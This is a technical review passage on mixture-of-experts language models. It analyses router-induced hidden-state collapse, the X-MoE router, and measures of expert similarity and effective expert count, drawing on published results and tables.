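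The expert embeddings, by contrast, are weights, and the gate's gradient moves them too. The gradient on $e_j$ is $c_j h$, so the coefficient that pulls a hidden state toward an embedding also pulls the embedding toward the hidden state. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* shows that each embedding accumulates the hidden states of the tokens routed to its expert. When the paper replaced the learned embeddings with running averages of those hidden states, which received no gradient, perplexity rose by only 2.6 percent, from 15.01 to 15.40, and the load was more even than with a learned router. Tokens can therefore end up near an expert's embedding because the embedding moved toward them.

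Closeness to the embedding may also be useful. In OLMoE, the same paper removed the component along each selected expert's embedding from that expert's input, keeping the choice of experts and the gates fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the typical increase from removing a control direction taken from the expert's own weights. The experts evidently use the information along their embeddings, so a hidden state with more of that component isn't necessarily poorer.

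### Hidden states and experts

The derivation concerns the inputs that experts receive. If both of its conclusions held completely, as in the toy layer whose hidden states gathered around four embeddings, each expert would train on its own narrow kind of input, which should make the experts differ. The waste would instead be within each expert, because an expert whose inputs are nearly identical needs to compute little more than one constant correction, which a few hundred numbers could store.

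Even so, Do and colleagues, like *SimSMoE*, credit the 2022 paper with finding that experts become alike. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026), by contrast, studies how routing probability concentrates on a few experts and lists the clustering of hidden states around experts as a separate thing to observe.

### What the RC measure recorded

Chi and colleagues also looked for collapse by computing RC (the spread of hidden states within expert groups, relative to the spread between groups) at successive points in training. In the baseline, RC fell steadily but never got close to zero. With their modified router, RC was higher and rose over time.

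This is a real difference between the two models, but a falling RC isn't necessarily harmful. RC also falls when a router gets better at sending similar tokens to the same expert and different tokens to different experts. Successful specialization would therefore produce the same curve as the collapse that the derivation predicts. Each model's own router also defines the groups, so a gap between the two curves can come from different sorting as well as different hidden states.

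RC also can't test the subspace claim. With 32 groups, the group averages differ from one another along at most 31 directions, and the pseudo-inverse in $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})$ discards everything outside them. The spread of the hidden states in the remaining 737 dimensions therefore doesn't affect RC. Testing the claim would require counting the dimensions in which hidden states vary, which the paper doesn't do.

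The paper's two-dimensional maps of the token space are also difficult to interpret because they plot different kinds of vectors. The baseline map plots 768-dimensional hidden states, and tokens from different experts are mixed together in one region, which the paper presents as a sign of collapse. The map for the modified router plots the 16-dimensional vectors that the router uses for scoring, and it shows clearly separated clusters. A router's scoring space should separate experts well, so these clusters don't show whether the underlying hidden states became more varied.

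### X-MoE, the proposed remedy

The modified router, X-MoE, changes how the layer scores experts in three ways. It first multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix $W$ that shrinks it from $d$ numbers to $d_e$, usually half the number of experts, or 16 in the main model. It then rescales the shrunken hidden state and the expert embedding to length 1, so that the score is their cosine similarity:

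$$s_i = \frac{(Wh) \cdot e_i}{\lVert Wh \rVert\, \lVert e_i \rVert}.$$

This L2 normalisation prevents the router from choosing an expert merely because its embedding is long. Finally, the gate divides each score by a learned temperature $\tau$ before taking the softmax or sigmoid. Without this division, the gates would be too weak, because cosine scores lie between −1 and 1. With 32 experts, even a perfect match would get a softmax gate of at most 0.19. At the starting temperature of 0.3, the limit is 0.96.

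X-MoE doesn't fit the dimension argument well. The gradient from its gate passes back through $W$, which has only 16 rows, so it lies in a subspace of at most 16 dimensions, compared with up to 31 for the baseline. If a small subspace were the problem, X-MoE should make it worse. The projection might instead help by leaving more of the hidden state unaffected by the router, but by that reasoning the baseline's small number of experts would also be an advantage.

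Chi and colleagues tested X-MoE in an encoder with 12 transformer layers and one sparse layer after the sixth. They trained it to fill in masked words in text in 94 languages. For most tests, they then trained the model further on English examples of a task (fine-tuning) and measured how well it did the task in other languages. The table gives the main results. XTREME is a collection of such tasks, and its scores are averages over five runs. The translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

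| Test | Dense model | MoE baseline | X-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTREME average, softmax gate | 61.4 | 63.8 | 65.3 |
| XTREME average, sigmoid gate | 61.4 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| Masked-word perplexity, softmax gate | 23.51 | 19.02 | 18.72 |
| Masked-word perplexity, sigmoid gate | 23.51 | 19.59 | 19.12 |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 29.1 | 29.7 | 30.2 |

X-MoE beat the baseline in every row, and in eight of the nine translation directions. With the softmax gate, adding the sparse layer cut perplexity (lower is better) by 4.49, and X-MoE cut it by another 0.30. On XTREME, the sparse layer added 2.4 points and X-MoE another 1.5. Relative to the sparse layer's gain, the new router therefore helped much more after fine-tuning than on the pretraining task.

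Part of the fine-tuning gain is unrelated to scoring, because X-MoE also freezes the router and the experts during fine-tuning so that training on a small dataset can't change them. The ablation removed parts of the method one at a time to measure how much each contributed. It used the sigmoid gate and two tasks, XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and MLQA (question answering, measured by F1 score).

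| Projection | L2 normalisation | Frozen in fine-tuning | XNLI | MLQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 72.2 | 64.3 |
| no | yes | yes | 71.5 | 63.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 71.4 | 63.0 |
| yes | yes | no | 71.7 | 63.9 |
| no | no | yes | 71.6 | 63.6 |
| no | no | no | 71.2 | 63.2 |

The bottom row has the same scores as the sigmoid baseline in the main comparison, which suggests that the baseline wasn't frozen. Freezing alone raised XNLI from 71.2 to 71.6 and MLQA from 63.2 to 63.6, more than a third of the total improvement on each benchmark.

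With freezing, the projection alone did slightly worse than the ordinary linear router (71.4 against 71.6 on XNLI), as did normalisation alone. Only the two together helped. This fits poorly with the theory, because the projection is the part that separates the hidden state from the expert embeddings. Widening the projection by raising $d_e$ from 16 to 128 lowered the XNLI score to 71.2.

Steadier routing could explain some of the improvement. After the first 15,000 of 125,000 training steps, tokens in X-MoE changed experts between checkpoints much less often than tokens in the baseline. Across 12 fine-tuning runs of each model on XNLI with different random seeds, the baseline's final token assignments varied, while X-MoE's were nearly the same every time. An expert that keeps receiving the same kind of token has a more stable task to learn, whether or not hidden states collapse.

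The comparison can't separate these explanations because the two routers differ in projection, normalisation and temperature. A direct test of the derivation would be to train two models with the same router and block the gate's gradient from reaching the hidden state in one of them. If that gradient causes collapse, the hidden states in the blocked model should stay more varied.

### Later comparisons of the two routers

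Other researchers have since compared linear routers with X-MoE or similar cosine routers, on different data and with more experts. Their results are mixed.

In *L2R*, Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 10 billion tokens with OLMoE's design and training recipe, using 64 experts per layer, eight of which ran for each token. X-MoE averaged 41.5 on a set of benchmarks, and the linear router averaged 39.6. In an image classifier with 16 experts, X-MoE was no better than the linear router.

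The most informative run kept the ordinary linear router, without projection, but changed the scoring rule to limit how much the lengths of the hidden state and the embedding can affect the score. This router reached 41.6, within a tenth of a point of X-MoE, while a low-dimensional router with plain dot-product scores reached only 40.3. In this setting, controlling the scale of the scores gives most of X-MoE's advantage while letting the hidden states interact with full-size embeddings.

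Yang and colleagues also describe a different problem with linear routers. When the hidden space has far more dimensions than there are experts, the angles between hidden states vary little across pairs of tokens, so the router's scores are close together and its choices are uncertain. Like the 2022 argument, this explanation requires $N$ to be small relative to $d$, but it doesn't depend on any pull from the gradient.

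With more experts, the linear router did better than the cosine router. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) trained matched models with 256 experts and three random seeds, and the linear router had slightly lower perplexity. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) used 1,024 single-neuron experts and a hidden size of 1,024, with cosine scores computed in 64 dimensions. Their linear router outperformed the cosine router by a wider margin, though it had 5.3 times as many routing parameters. Giving the cosine router the same number of routing parameters closed 67 percent of the gap.

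| Setting | Measure | Linear router | Cosine router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 32 experts (2022) | Perplexity, lower is better | 19.02 | 18.72 |
| OLMoE recipe, 64 experts | Benchmark average, higher is better | 39.6 | 41.5 |
| Image classifier, 16 experts | Accuracy (%), higher is better | 74.12 | 74.07 |
| Language model, 256 experts | Perplexity, lower is better | 12.45 | 12.57 |
| Language model, 1,024 experts | Perplexity, lower is better | 32.76 | 33.93 |

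The cosine router helped language models with 32 or 64 experts but not those with 256 or more. That fits the requirement that $N$ be much smaller than $d$, but the studies also differ in data, model size and training recipe. All the models were small by current standards, and the one with 1,024 experts had about 76 million parameters.

Wong and colleagues tested the projection on its own with 192 experts and a hidden size of 128. They trained models to memorise invented names and phone numbers, and found that models whose router projected to 16 dimensions memorised as many entries as those with a full linear router. The projection saved computation without improving or harming what the experts learned. The cosine router also has weaknesses. *Statistical Advantages of Perturbing Cosine Router in Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that a perturbed version beat the plain one on all three language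 datasets tested.

Hidden states do become similar in some large models, but the router's gradient needn't be the cause. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) found that in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated exactly the same experts. The paper hypothesizes that late hidden states converge because they mostly encode the coming output, and gpt-oss starts its answers with the same few formatting tokens whatever the prompt. The router then picks the same experts because its inputs are similar. Removing the chat template, the fixed markers placed around a user's message, weakened the convergence.

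## How similar pairs of experts are, in weights and in outputs

The most direct test of expert redundancy is to compare two experts from the same layer. Researchers compare either their weights or their outputs, and the two comparisons often disagree. When experts start from random weights, the weight matrices of any two usually end up almost perpendicular, but their outputs may be almost perpendicular or strongly alike, and the weights don't show which.

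### Four measures of similarity

The simplest measure is weight cosine. It treats an expert's weight matrix as one long list of numbers, $w_i$, and takes the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert w_j \rVert}.$$

Two unrelated random lists of $n$ numbers typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. Each matrix in a DeepSeekMoE expert has 2.9 million entries, so chance alone would give a cosine of about 0.0006.

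Weight cosine compares entries position by position, although the order of an expert's neurons is arbitrary. A neuron is one entry of the expanded list inside the expert, together with its rows in $W_{up}$ and $W_{gate}$ and its column in $W_{down}$. Suppose two experts have two neurons each and work on hidden states of two numbers, with an activation that replaces negative numbers by zero. All three matrices of expert A are $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, and all three of expert B are $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$. Written as lists, these are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), so their cosine is 0. Given $h = (3, 1)$, the neurons of expert A have values 9 and 1, and the expert outputs (9, 1). The neurons of expert B have values 1 and 9, but its $W_{down}$ swaps them, so it also outputs (9, 1). The outputs agree for every input because expert B is expert A with its neurons in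 a different order.

Reversing every sign in both $W_{up}$ and $W_{down}$ also leaves an expert's function unchanged, yet the cosine similarity between the old and new versions of each matrix is −1.

Output cosine avoids these problems by giving both experts the same hidden state and comparing the directions of their outputs. It ignores the outputs' sizes, and the result depends on which tokens are used. If researchers run every expert on every token, most comparisons involve tokens that the router would not send to either expert. If they use only the experts that the router selected, they get little data on pairs that rarely run together.

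Mean squared overlap squares the cosine for each pair and averages over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos^2(w_i, w_j).$$

Squared cosine similarity works for outputs as well as weights. Squaring stops positive and negative cosines from cancelling, but it makes small similarities look even smaller, since a cosine of 0.1 becomes an overlap of 0.01.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests whether two experts treat the same tokens as alike. Put one expert's outputs for $m$ tokens into a matrix with a row for each token, and subtract from each column its average. Call the result $\tilde A$, and the second expert's version $\tilde B$. Then

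$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \tilde A^\top \tilde B \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde A^\top \tilde A \rVert_F\, \lVert \tilde B^\top \tilde B \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the norm of a matrix. The value runs from 0 to 1. Subtracting the averages removes any constant that an expert adds to every token. CKA also doesn't change if one expert's outputs are all rotated by the same angle, which makes it a generous test of redundancy. The layers above respond to particular directions, so an expert with rotated outputs couldn't replace the original.

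| Pair of experts | Weight cosine | Output cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same neurons in a different order | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same expert with its output rotated by 90° | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Outputs share a large constant and otherwise vary independently | depends on the weights | above 0.99 | 0 |

CKA needs many tokens to be reliable. With $m$ tokens, two experts whose outputs are unrelated random vectors of length $p$ have a CKA of about $p/(m+p)$, which is one half when $m = p$.

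### Weights in trained models

In 2024, Lo and colleagues compared the experts within each layer of Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter model from xAI with eight very wide experts per layer. The cosine similarities between experts' weights were close to zero in DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, and mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in Mixtral.

Mixtral's experts were more similar to the corresponding feed-forward layer of Mistral 7B, an earlier dense model from the same company, than they were to each other. Their cosine similarity with that layer was about 0.6. Lo and colleagues suspect that Mistral AI, which hasn't published its method, built Mixtral by copying Mistral 7B's layers into the experts and training further. The measured similarities fit this explanation. If each expert had started as the same layer and then drifted in its own random direction, a cosine of 0.6 with that layer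 would imply one of $0.6^2 = 0.36$ between experts. The similarity between experts would then be left over from initialisation, and training would have reduced it. In many layers, one expert was less similar both to the other experts and to the Mistral layer.

Zhao, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *PuzzleMoE*, found almost the same pattern using the Pearson correlation, which is closely related to cosine similarity. The average correlation between experts was 0.26 for Mixtral, 0.0006 for DeepSeekMoE and 0.0000 for Qwen1.5-MoE.

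Two experts with similar neurons in different orders could have a near-zero cosine. Lo and colleagues tested for this on a few layers, using an algorithm that finds the neuron ordering that maximises the cosine between two experts. Similarity in DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1 rose substantially in relative terms but reached only about 0.01. The algorithm ordered each of the three matrices separately, which allows more freedom than a real reordering of neurons, so 0.01 is if anything too high. Differences in neuron order therefore don't explain the low cosines.

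Reordering the neurons changed little in Mixtral because most were already lined up with their best match. *SlimMoE* (2025) found the same correspondence when it paired each neuron of one Mixtral expert with the most similar neuron of another. The matches tended to be at the same positions, as they would be if the experts had once been copies. In Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model, the best matches were much weaker and had no such pattern. The paper uses this difference to explain why removing experts damaged Phi-3.5-MoE more than earlier studies had reported for other models, mostly Mixtral.

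Single weights can look similar even when whole matrices don't. Zhao and colleagues call two weights similar if their sizes, regardless of sign, differ by less than a fraction $\tau$ of their sum. For independent weights from the same bell curve centred on zero, they derive the probability of this as

$$P = \frac{2}{\pi}\left[\arctan\frac{1+\tau}{1-\tau} - \arctan\frac{1-\tau}{1+\tau}\right].$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, a quarter of all positions qualify by chance. The measured shares in DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE follow this formula closely, so the paper's "substantial element-wise redundancies" are about what two unrelated matrices would have. They may still be useful for compression, but they aren't evidence that experts learned the same thing. Only Mixtral departs from the formula, and its experts are correlated.

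### The 99 percent figure

The best-known number on expert similarity also comes from counting individual weights. In 2023, Liu and colleagues copied BERT experts from one layer, fine-tuned them briefly, and reported that the experts' weights differed by less than 0.001 at 99 percent of positions. If the weights were independent, with the standard deviation of 0.02 that BERT uses for its initial weights, only about 3 percent of positions would be that close by chance.

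The result shows that fine-tuning on small tasks may leave copied experts nearly identical, but it is not evidence about experts that start from different random weights and train on billions of tokens. The paper's abstract describes 99 percent similarity in "representations", although the count covers parameters, and later papers have repeated the phrase.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether making the experts more different would help. Their optimiser periodically restricts each expert's updates to directions perpendicular to the inputs of the other experts. This raised the variance of the weights across experts on all eight tasks that they used from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, by amounts that ranged from 2 percent to a factor of 3.5. The average GLUE scores also rose:

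| Starting model | Standard optimiser | Orthogonal optimiser | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.68 | 83.30 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa | 82.96 | 83.86 | 0.90 |
| ALBERT | 82.92 | 83.58 | 0.66 |

These gains are small for a model in which nearly all expert parameters were supposedly duplicates, and a single small task, RTE, supplied 60 percent of RoBERTa's gain. When Liu and colleagues applied the perpendicular updates more often, the experts became less similar, but the best result on one task came with infrequent updates. They argue that experts should stay somewhat similar, because the tokens they receive come from the same dataset, and that the aim should be to balance similarity and difference.

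### Outputs can agree when weights don't

To compare outputs, Lo and colleagues ran each model normally and saved the hidden states between layers. They then fed each layer its saved input with all its experts switched on. Mixtral's experts gave fairly similar outputs, and the two the router had chosen tended to be more alike than the others. DeepSeekMoE's outputs were mostly close to perpendicular, in line with its weights.

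Grok-1 did not fit the pattern, because its experts' weights were unrelated but their outputs were highly similar for every token that Lo and colleagues examined in a short test phrase. They speculate that Grok-1's experts, with 32,768 neurons each, may be large enough to learn comprehensive knowledge and therefore behave much alike. The evidence is thin because the model was too expensive to run on more than the phrase and about 1,100 tokens of Wikipedia articles. For Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, they repeated the analysis on about 538,000 tokens of encyclopedia text, mathematics and code.

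Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, found the same combination in a much smaller model, where large size can't be the cause. The model was trained on simple children's stories and has about 130 million parameters, with six layers of eight experts and $k = 2$. The mean squared overlap between the experts' $W_{up}$ matrices was 0.00054, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.02. The mean squared overlap between the outputs of the two experts that ran on each token was 0.572, or a cosine of about 0.76.

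Kim then added a penalty on weight overlap to the training loss, with strength $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Weight overlap | Output overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00054 | 0.572 |
| 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.581 |
| 0.01 | 0.00116 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 0.00204 | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 0.00278 | 0.564 |

The penalty was meant to reduce weight overlap, but overlap rose by 114 percent at $\lambda = 0.01$, the figure Kim highlights, and to five times the baseline at $\lambda = 0.2$. Output overlap barely changed. Perplexity at $\lambda = 0.001$ was 6.00, against 5.94 without the penalty, which is well within the variation between five random seeds. On a larger set of Wikipedia text, perplexity improved slightly, from 3.76 to 3.73.

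It is odd that the penalty increased the quantity it penalises. Kim suggests that it interferes with normal training, but this is a guess, and an implementation mistake could also explain the increase. The gap between weights and outputs was already there with no penalty, so it doesn't depend on this part of the experiment. Kim also concludes from a correlation of −0.29 over seven penalty strengths that weight and output overlap are independent. With so few points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.86 to 0.59, so a strong relationship in either direction is possible.

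The study is also limited in scale, and Kim notes that the gap may differ in models with more than a billion parameters. The training also had no load-balancing loss. Measuring only the two selected experts may exaggerate how similar the layer's experts are, since in Mixtral the selected experts were more similar than the rest.

### Why perpendicular weights don't give perpendicular outputs

Kim's explanation starts from an expert simplified to one matrix, with output $z = Wh$. The flattened weights of two such experts are perpendicular when

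$$\mathrm{tr}(W_1^\top W_2) = 0.$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dot product of the two outputs for a hidden state $h$ is

$$z_1 \cdot z_2 = h^\top W_1^\top W_2\, h,$$

and it depends on every entry of $W_1^\top W_2$. A zero trace only requires the diagonal entries to cancel. The off-diagonal entries can have any value.

The matrices $W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ and $W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ from the two-neuron example satisfy the condition, because their product has zeros on its diagonal. The dot product of their outputs for an input $h = (h_1, h_2)$ is $2h_1h_2$. For $h = (3, 1)$ the outputs are (3, 1) and (1, 3), with a cosine of 0.6. For $h = (1, 1)$ the cosine is 1, for $(1, 0)$ it is 0, and for $(1, -1)$ it is −1.

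Averaging over tokens doesn't fix this. The average dot product is $\mathrm{tr}(W_1^\top W_2 \Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over all tokens. Perpendicular weights guarantee that it is zero only if hidden states spread evenly in all directions. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ usually have the same sign, the outputs agree on average. Even with evenly spread hidden states, the mean squared overlap of the outputs in this example is 0.5, although the weights' overlap is 0.

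This proves that perpendicular weights don't guarantee dissimilar outputs, but it can't by itself account for Kim's 0.57. In a model with 512-dimensional hidden states, like Kim's, the same swapping of neighbouring entries would give an overlap of only 0.004 if the hidden states were evenly spread, so something else must make the outputs similar. Kim suggests, without testing either explanation, that text produces hidden states concentrated in a few directions and that the experts' activation function and rescaling steps compress the angles between outputs. A third possibility is that every expert adds the same constant to every token. CKA would help to check for this because it removes such constants.

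### Does similarity fall with depth?

Lo and colleagues found that similarity between experts fell from the early layers to the later ones, then jumped in the last layer. In Mixtral, both weights and outputs followed this pattern, and many output similarities exceeded 0.8 in the last two layers. DeepSeekMoE's outputs followed the same pattern at lower values.

If experts are more diverse in deeper layers, replacing them with an ordinary feed-forward layer should hurt a model's performance more there than in earlier layers. Lo and colleagues trained six models with 24 layers and 3.6 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens. One model had experts in every layer, and the other five each had an ordinary layer at a different position.

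| Position of the ordinary layer | Benchmark average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.84 | 8.51 |
| 1 | 39.42 | 8.50 |
| 6 | 38.55 | 8.49 |
| 12 | 38.21 | 8.51 |
| 18 | 37.99 | 8.59 |
| 24 | 38.94 | 8.58 |

The benchmark average follows the predicted pattern, including the recovery at the last layer. Perplexity follows it only in part, because it was almost as bad with the ordinary layer at position 24 as at position 18. The differences are small, so these results only modestly support the prediction.

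Other measurements disagree about depth. In Kim's model, weight overlap was about ten times higher in the last two layers than in the early ones. *OrderMoE* (2026), a paper on running models across several small devices, reports that experts are generally more similar in deeper layers. It compares the router scores that two experts receive over the same tokens, which measures whether the router sends them similar text. Two experts can receive similar text and process it differently. Lo and colleagues found that pairs of experts with similar expert embeddings tended to have similar $W_{gate}$ matrices in DeepSeekMoE (squared correlation 0.40) and Mixtral (0.33), but in the later layers of Grok-1 the relation was mostly reversed. For $W_{up}$ and $W_{down}$ the squared correlation was at most 0.07, so the similarity of two experts' embeddings predicts little about the similarity of most of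 their weights.

### Newer models with more experts

*Function Over Form* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts of models with 4.8 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them active. Each layer had 128 experts, and eight ran on each token. The models differed only in how training balanced or separated the experts. The paper reports the square root of CKA, computed on the expanded vector inside each expert before $W_{down}$ shrinks it, so the values don't directly describe the experts' final outputs.

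| Training method | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing bias | 0.263 | 0.115 | 8.462 |
| Load-balancing loss over the whole batch | 0.089 | 0.077 | 8.460 |
| Penalty on similar expert embeddings | 0.084 | 0.084 | 8.466 |
| Penalty on experts that share tokens | 0.086 | 0.071 | 8.443 |

Squaring the values gives ordinary CKA, which never exceeds 0.07, so by this measure the typical pair of experts has little in common under any of the four methods. The values also varied little across pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.031 in the least favourable case. If that figure covers all 8,128 pairs in the layer, at most about 14 of them could be exact copies.

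The model trained with the balancing bias had the most similar experts, yet it beat the model trained with the penalty on similar embeddings on five of six benchmarks. In layer 4, the bias produced values about three times those of the other methods, which means about nine times the ordinary CKA. The penalty that He and colleagues designed gave the best perplexity and low similarity, but the load-balancing loss gave almost the same similarity and no better perplexity than the bias.

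Some recent papers report much higher similarity in large models, but their results depend heavily on the measure. *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?* (2026) gives an average cosine of 0.908 between the 256 experts in the layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and treats many of them as near-duplicates. It compares usage profiles, which are vectors of only 14 entries that record the types of reasoning step and the stages of an answer at which each expert runs. If the entries can't be negative, cosines will be high even for unrelated experts. Two lists of 14 random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, have a cosine of about 0.75. In *ITC-MoE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did compare outputs, using CKA on SDAR-30B-A3B, a language model that fills in several masked positions at once. They infer redundancy from repeated patterns in a map of all expert pairs.

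A low average similarity can also hide duplicate experts. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* measures the average cosine between the outputs of all pairs of experts on the same token, over 4 million tokens, in models with 32 experts per layer. For its larger model, with 3.1 billion parameters, it reports 0.024 with the usual load-balancing loss and 0.003 with its own router penalty, in each case for the layer with the lowest value. Both values make the experts look almost perfectly distinct. But if twelve separate pairs out of the 496 were exact copies and every other pair had a cosine of zero, the average would still be only 0.024, even though twelve of the 32 experts would add nothing. With 128 experts, a layer of 64 duplicated pairs would average 0.008.

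The average similarity over pairs of experts becomes less sensitive to duplicates as layers gain experts. It also can't detect an expert whose output is a combination of several others' outputs but doesn't duplicate any one of them. For this reason, papers such as *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) analyse the outputs of a whole layer together.

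## How many distinct experts a layer really has

An effective number of experts summarizes a whole layer by estimating how many completely distinct experts would be as varied as the layer's actual ones. It can be far below the true number even when the experts have nothing in common, so an effective number of 40 in a layer of 64 experts does not necessarily mean that 24 of them are spare.

The idea comes from ecology, where an effective number of species gives less weight to rare ones. Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted it in *The Vendi Score* to measure the diversity of datasets and generative model output. A score of $m$ means a collection is as diverse as $m$ completely dissimilar items, where the user chooses the similarity measure.

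### Three effective numbers

Suppose that one vector of $d$ numbers, such as an average output, represents each of the $N$ experts in a layer. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $W$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which they extend furthest. The squares of the singular values add up to the total squared length of the rows, often called the energy, so direction $j$ has the share

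$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

Three formulas turn these shares into a number of experts:

$$r_{entropy} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big), \qquad PR = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}, \qquad r_{stable} = \frac{1}{p_1}.$$

The entropy effective rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank all equal $m$ when the energy is spread evenly over $m$ directions. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, place them in a single family, $(\sum_j p_j^q)^{1/(1-q)}$, where $p_j$ is the share of the energy in direction $j$. The entropy rank is the limit as $q$ approaches 1, the participation ratio is the case $q = 2$, and the stable rank is the limit as $q$ approaches infinity. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the largest shares, so for the same shares the stable rank is never above the participation ratio, which is never above the entropy rank.

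The same formulas work on a similarity kernel, an $N \times N$ table whose entry $K_{ij}$ is 1 if experts $i$ and $j$ are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. The eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the kernel replace the squared singular values, and the participation ratio becomes

$$PR = \frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Four experts with outputs (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) form two pairs of identical experts, and the pairs are perpendicular to each other. Each direction has half the energy, so all three numbers equal 2, the correct number of distinct experts.

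Suppose four experts have perpendicular outputs of lengths 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their energies are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the largest share is 0.75. The stable rank is 12/9 = 1.33 and the entropy rank is 2.31, although no expert duplicates any other. Scaling the four outputs to the same length would raise every score to 4. Without scaling, the scores depend on both whether the experts differ and whether their outputs are equally large.

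A third layer has eight experts with perpendicular outputs of length 1, and a ninth whose output is the sum of the other eight, scaled to length 1. The ninth output has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with each of the others, so no two experts have similar outputs, but the other eight together could replace the ninth.

| Layer | Distinct experts | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy rank |
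|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four perpendicular experts, lengths 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 2.31 |
| Eight perpendicular experts and their scaled sum | 8 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.7 |

The entropy rank and the participation ratio are close to the right answer in the third layer. The stable rank nearly halves because it divides the total energy by the energy in the strongest direction, and the ninth expert doubles the energy in one direction.

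### Effective numbers in two large models

In October 2026, *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* applied all three formulas to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 routed and two shared experts per layer and runs six of the routed ones on each token.

The researchers fed each model a small calibration set and recorded the output of every expert in every MoE layer. They averaged each expert's outputs over the tokens, giving one vector $\mu_i$ per expert, and calculated the entropy rank and the stable rank of these vectors. For the participation ratio, they also recorded how much each entry of the output varied from token to token, as a vector of standard deviations $s_i$. The distance between two experts was

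$$D_{ij} = \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 + \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2,$$

and the similarity kernel was

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{D_{ij}}{c\,\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the median distance between experts in the layer and $c$ is a scaling factor, set to 0.5 for the main results.

In every MoE layer of both models, all three numbers were at most 63 to 65 percent of the number of experts, or about 40 of 64 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and just over 80 of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper concludes that expert outputs have "substantial structured redundancy" and that a smaller set of complementary experts could be enough.

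### What unrelated experts would score

Interpreting these percentages requires knowing what unrelated experts would score. Even independent random vectors score below $N$, because some of them line up slightly by chance, and the direction where they line up most gets more than an equal share of the energy.

Lin (2022), in *Exact analytical relation between the entropy and the dominant eigenvalue*, sets out the relevant results from random-matrix theory. If the $N$ vectors have independent random entries with an average of zero, the largest squared singular value is about $(1+\sqrt{N/d})^2$ times the average vector's energy. The stable rank is then

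$$r_{stable} \approx \frac{N}{(1+\sqrt{N/d})^2}.$$

The logarithm of the entropy rank is about $\ln N - N/(2d)$. Page derived this formula for quantum systems in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem* (1993), and Lin checked it by simulation with $N = 128$, the number of experts in a Qwen3 layer.

The table below applies these formulas to the sizes of the two models in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*. The calculation is new, as that paper doesn't make this comparison. Both models have $d = 2{,}048$; the figure for DeepSeek-V2-Lite comes from *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025). The last column uses the first paper's kernel with $c = 0.5$ and assumes that all experts are equally far from each other.

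| Unrelated experts | Stable rank | Entropy rank | Participation ratio of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 46 (72%) | 63 (98%) | 30 (46%) |
| 128 | 82 (64%) | 124 (97%) | 38 (30%) |

For Qwen3, the baseline stable rank is 64 percent, about the same as the maximum the paper reports. A stable rank of 82 out of 128 would therefore not be evidence of redundancy. The baseline for DeepSeek-V2-Lite is higher, at 72 percent.

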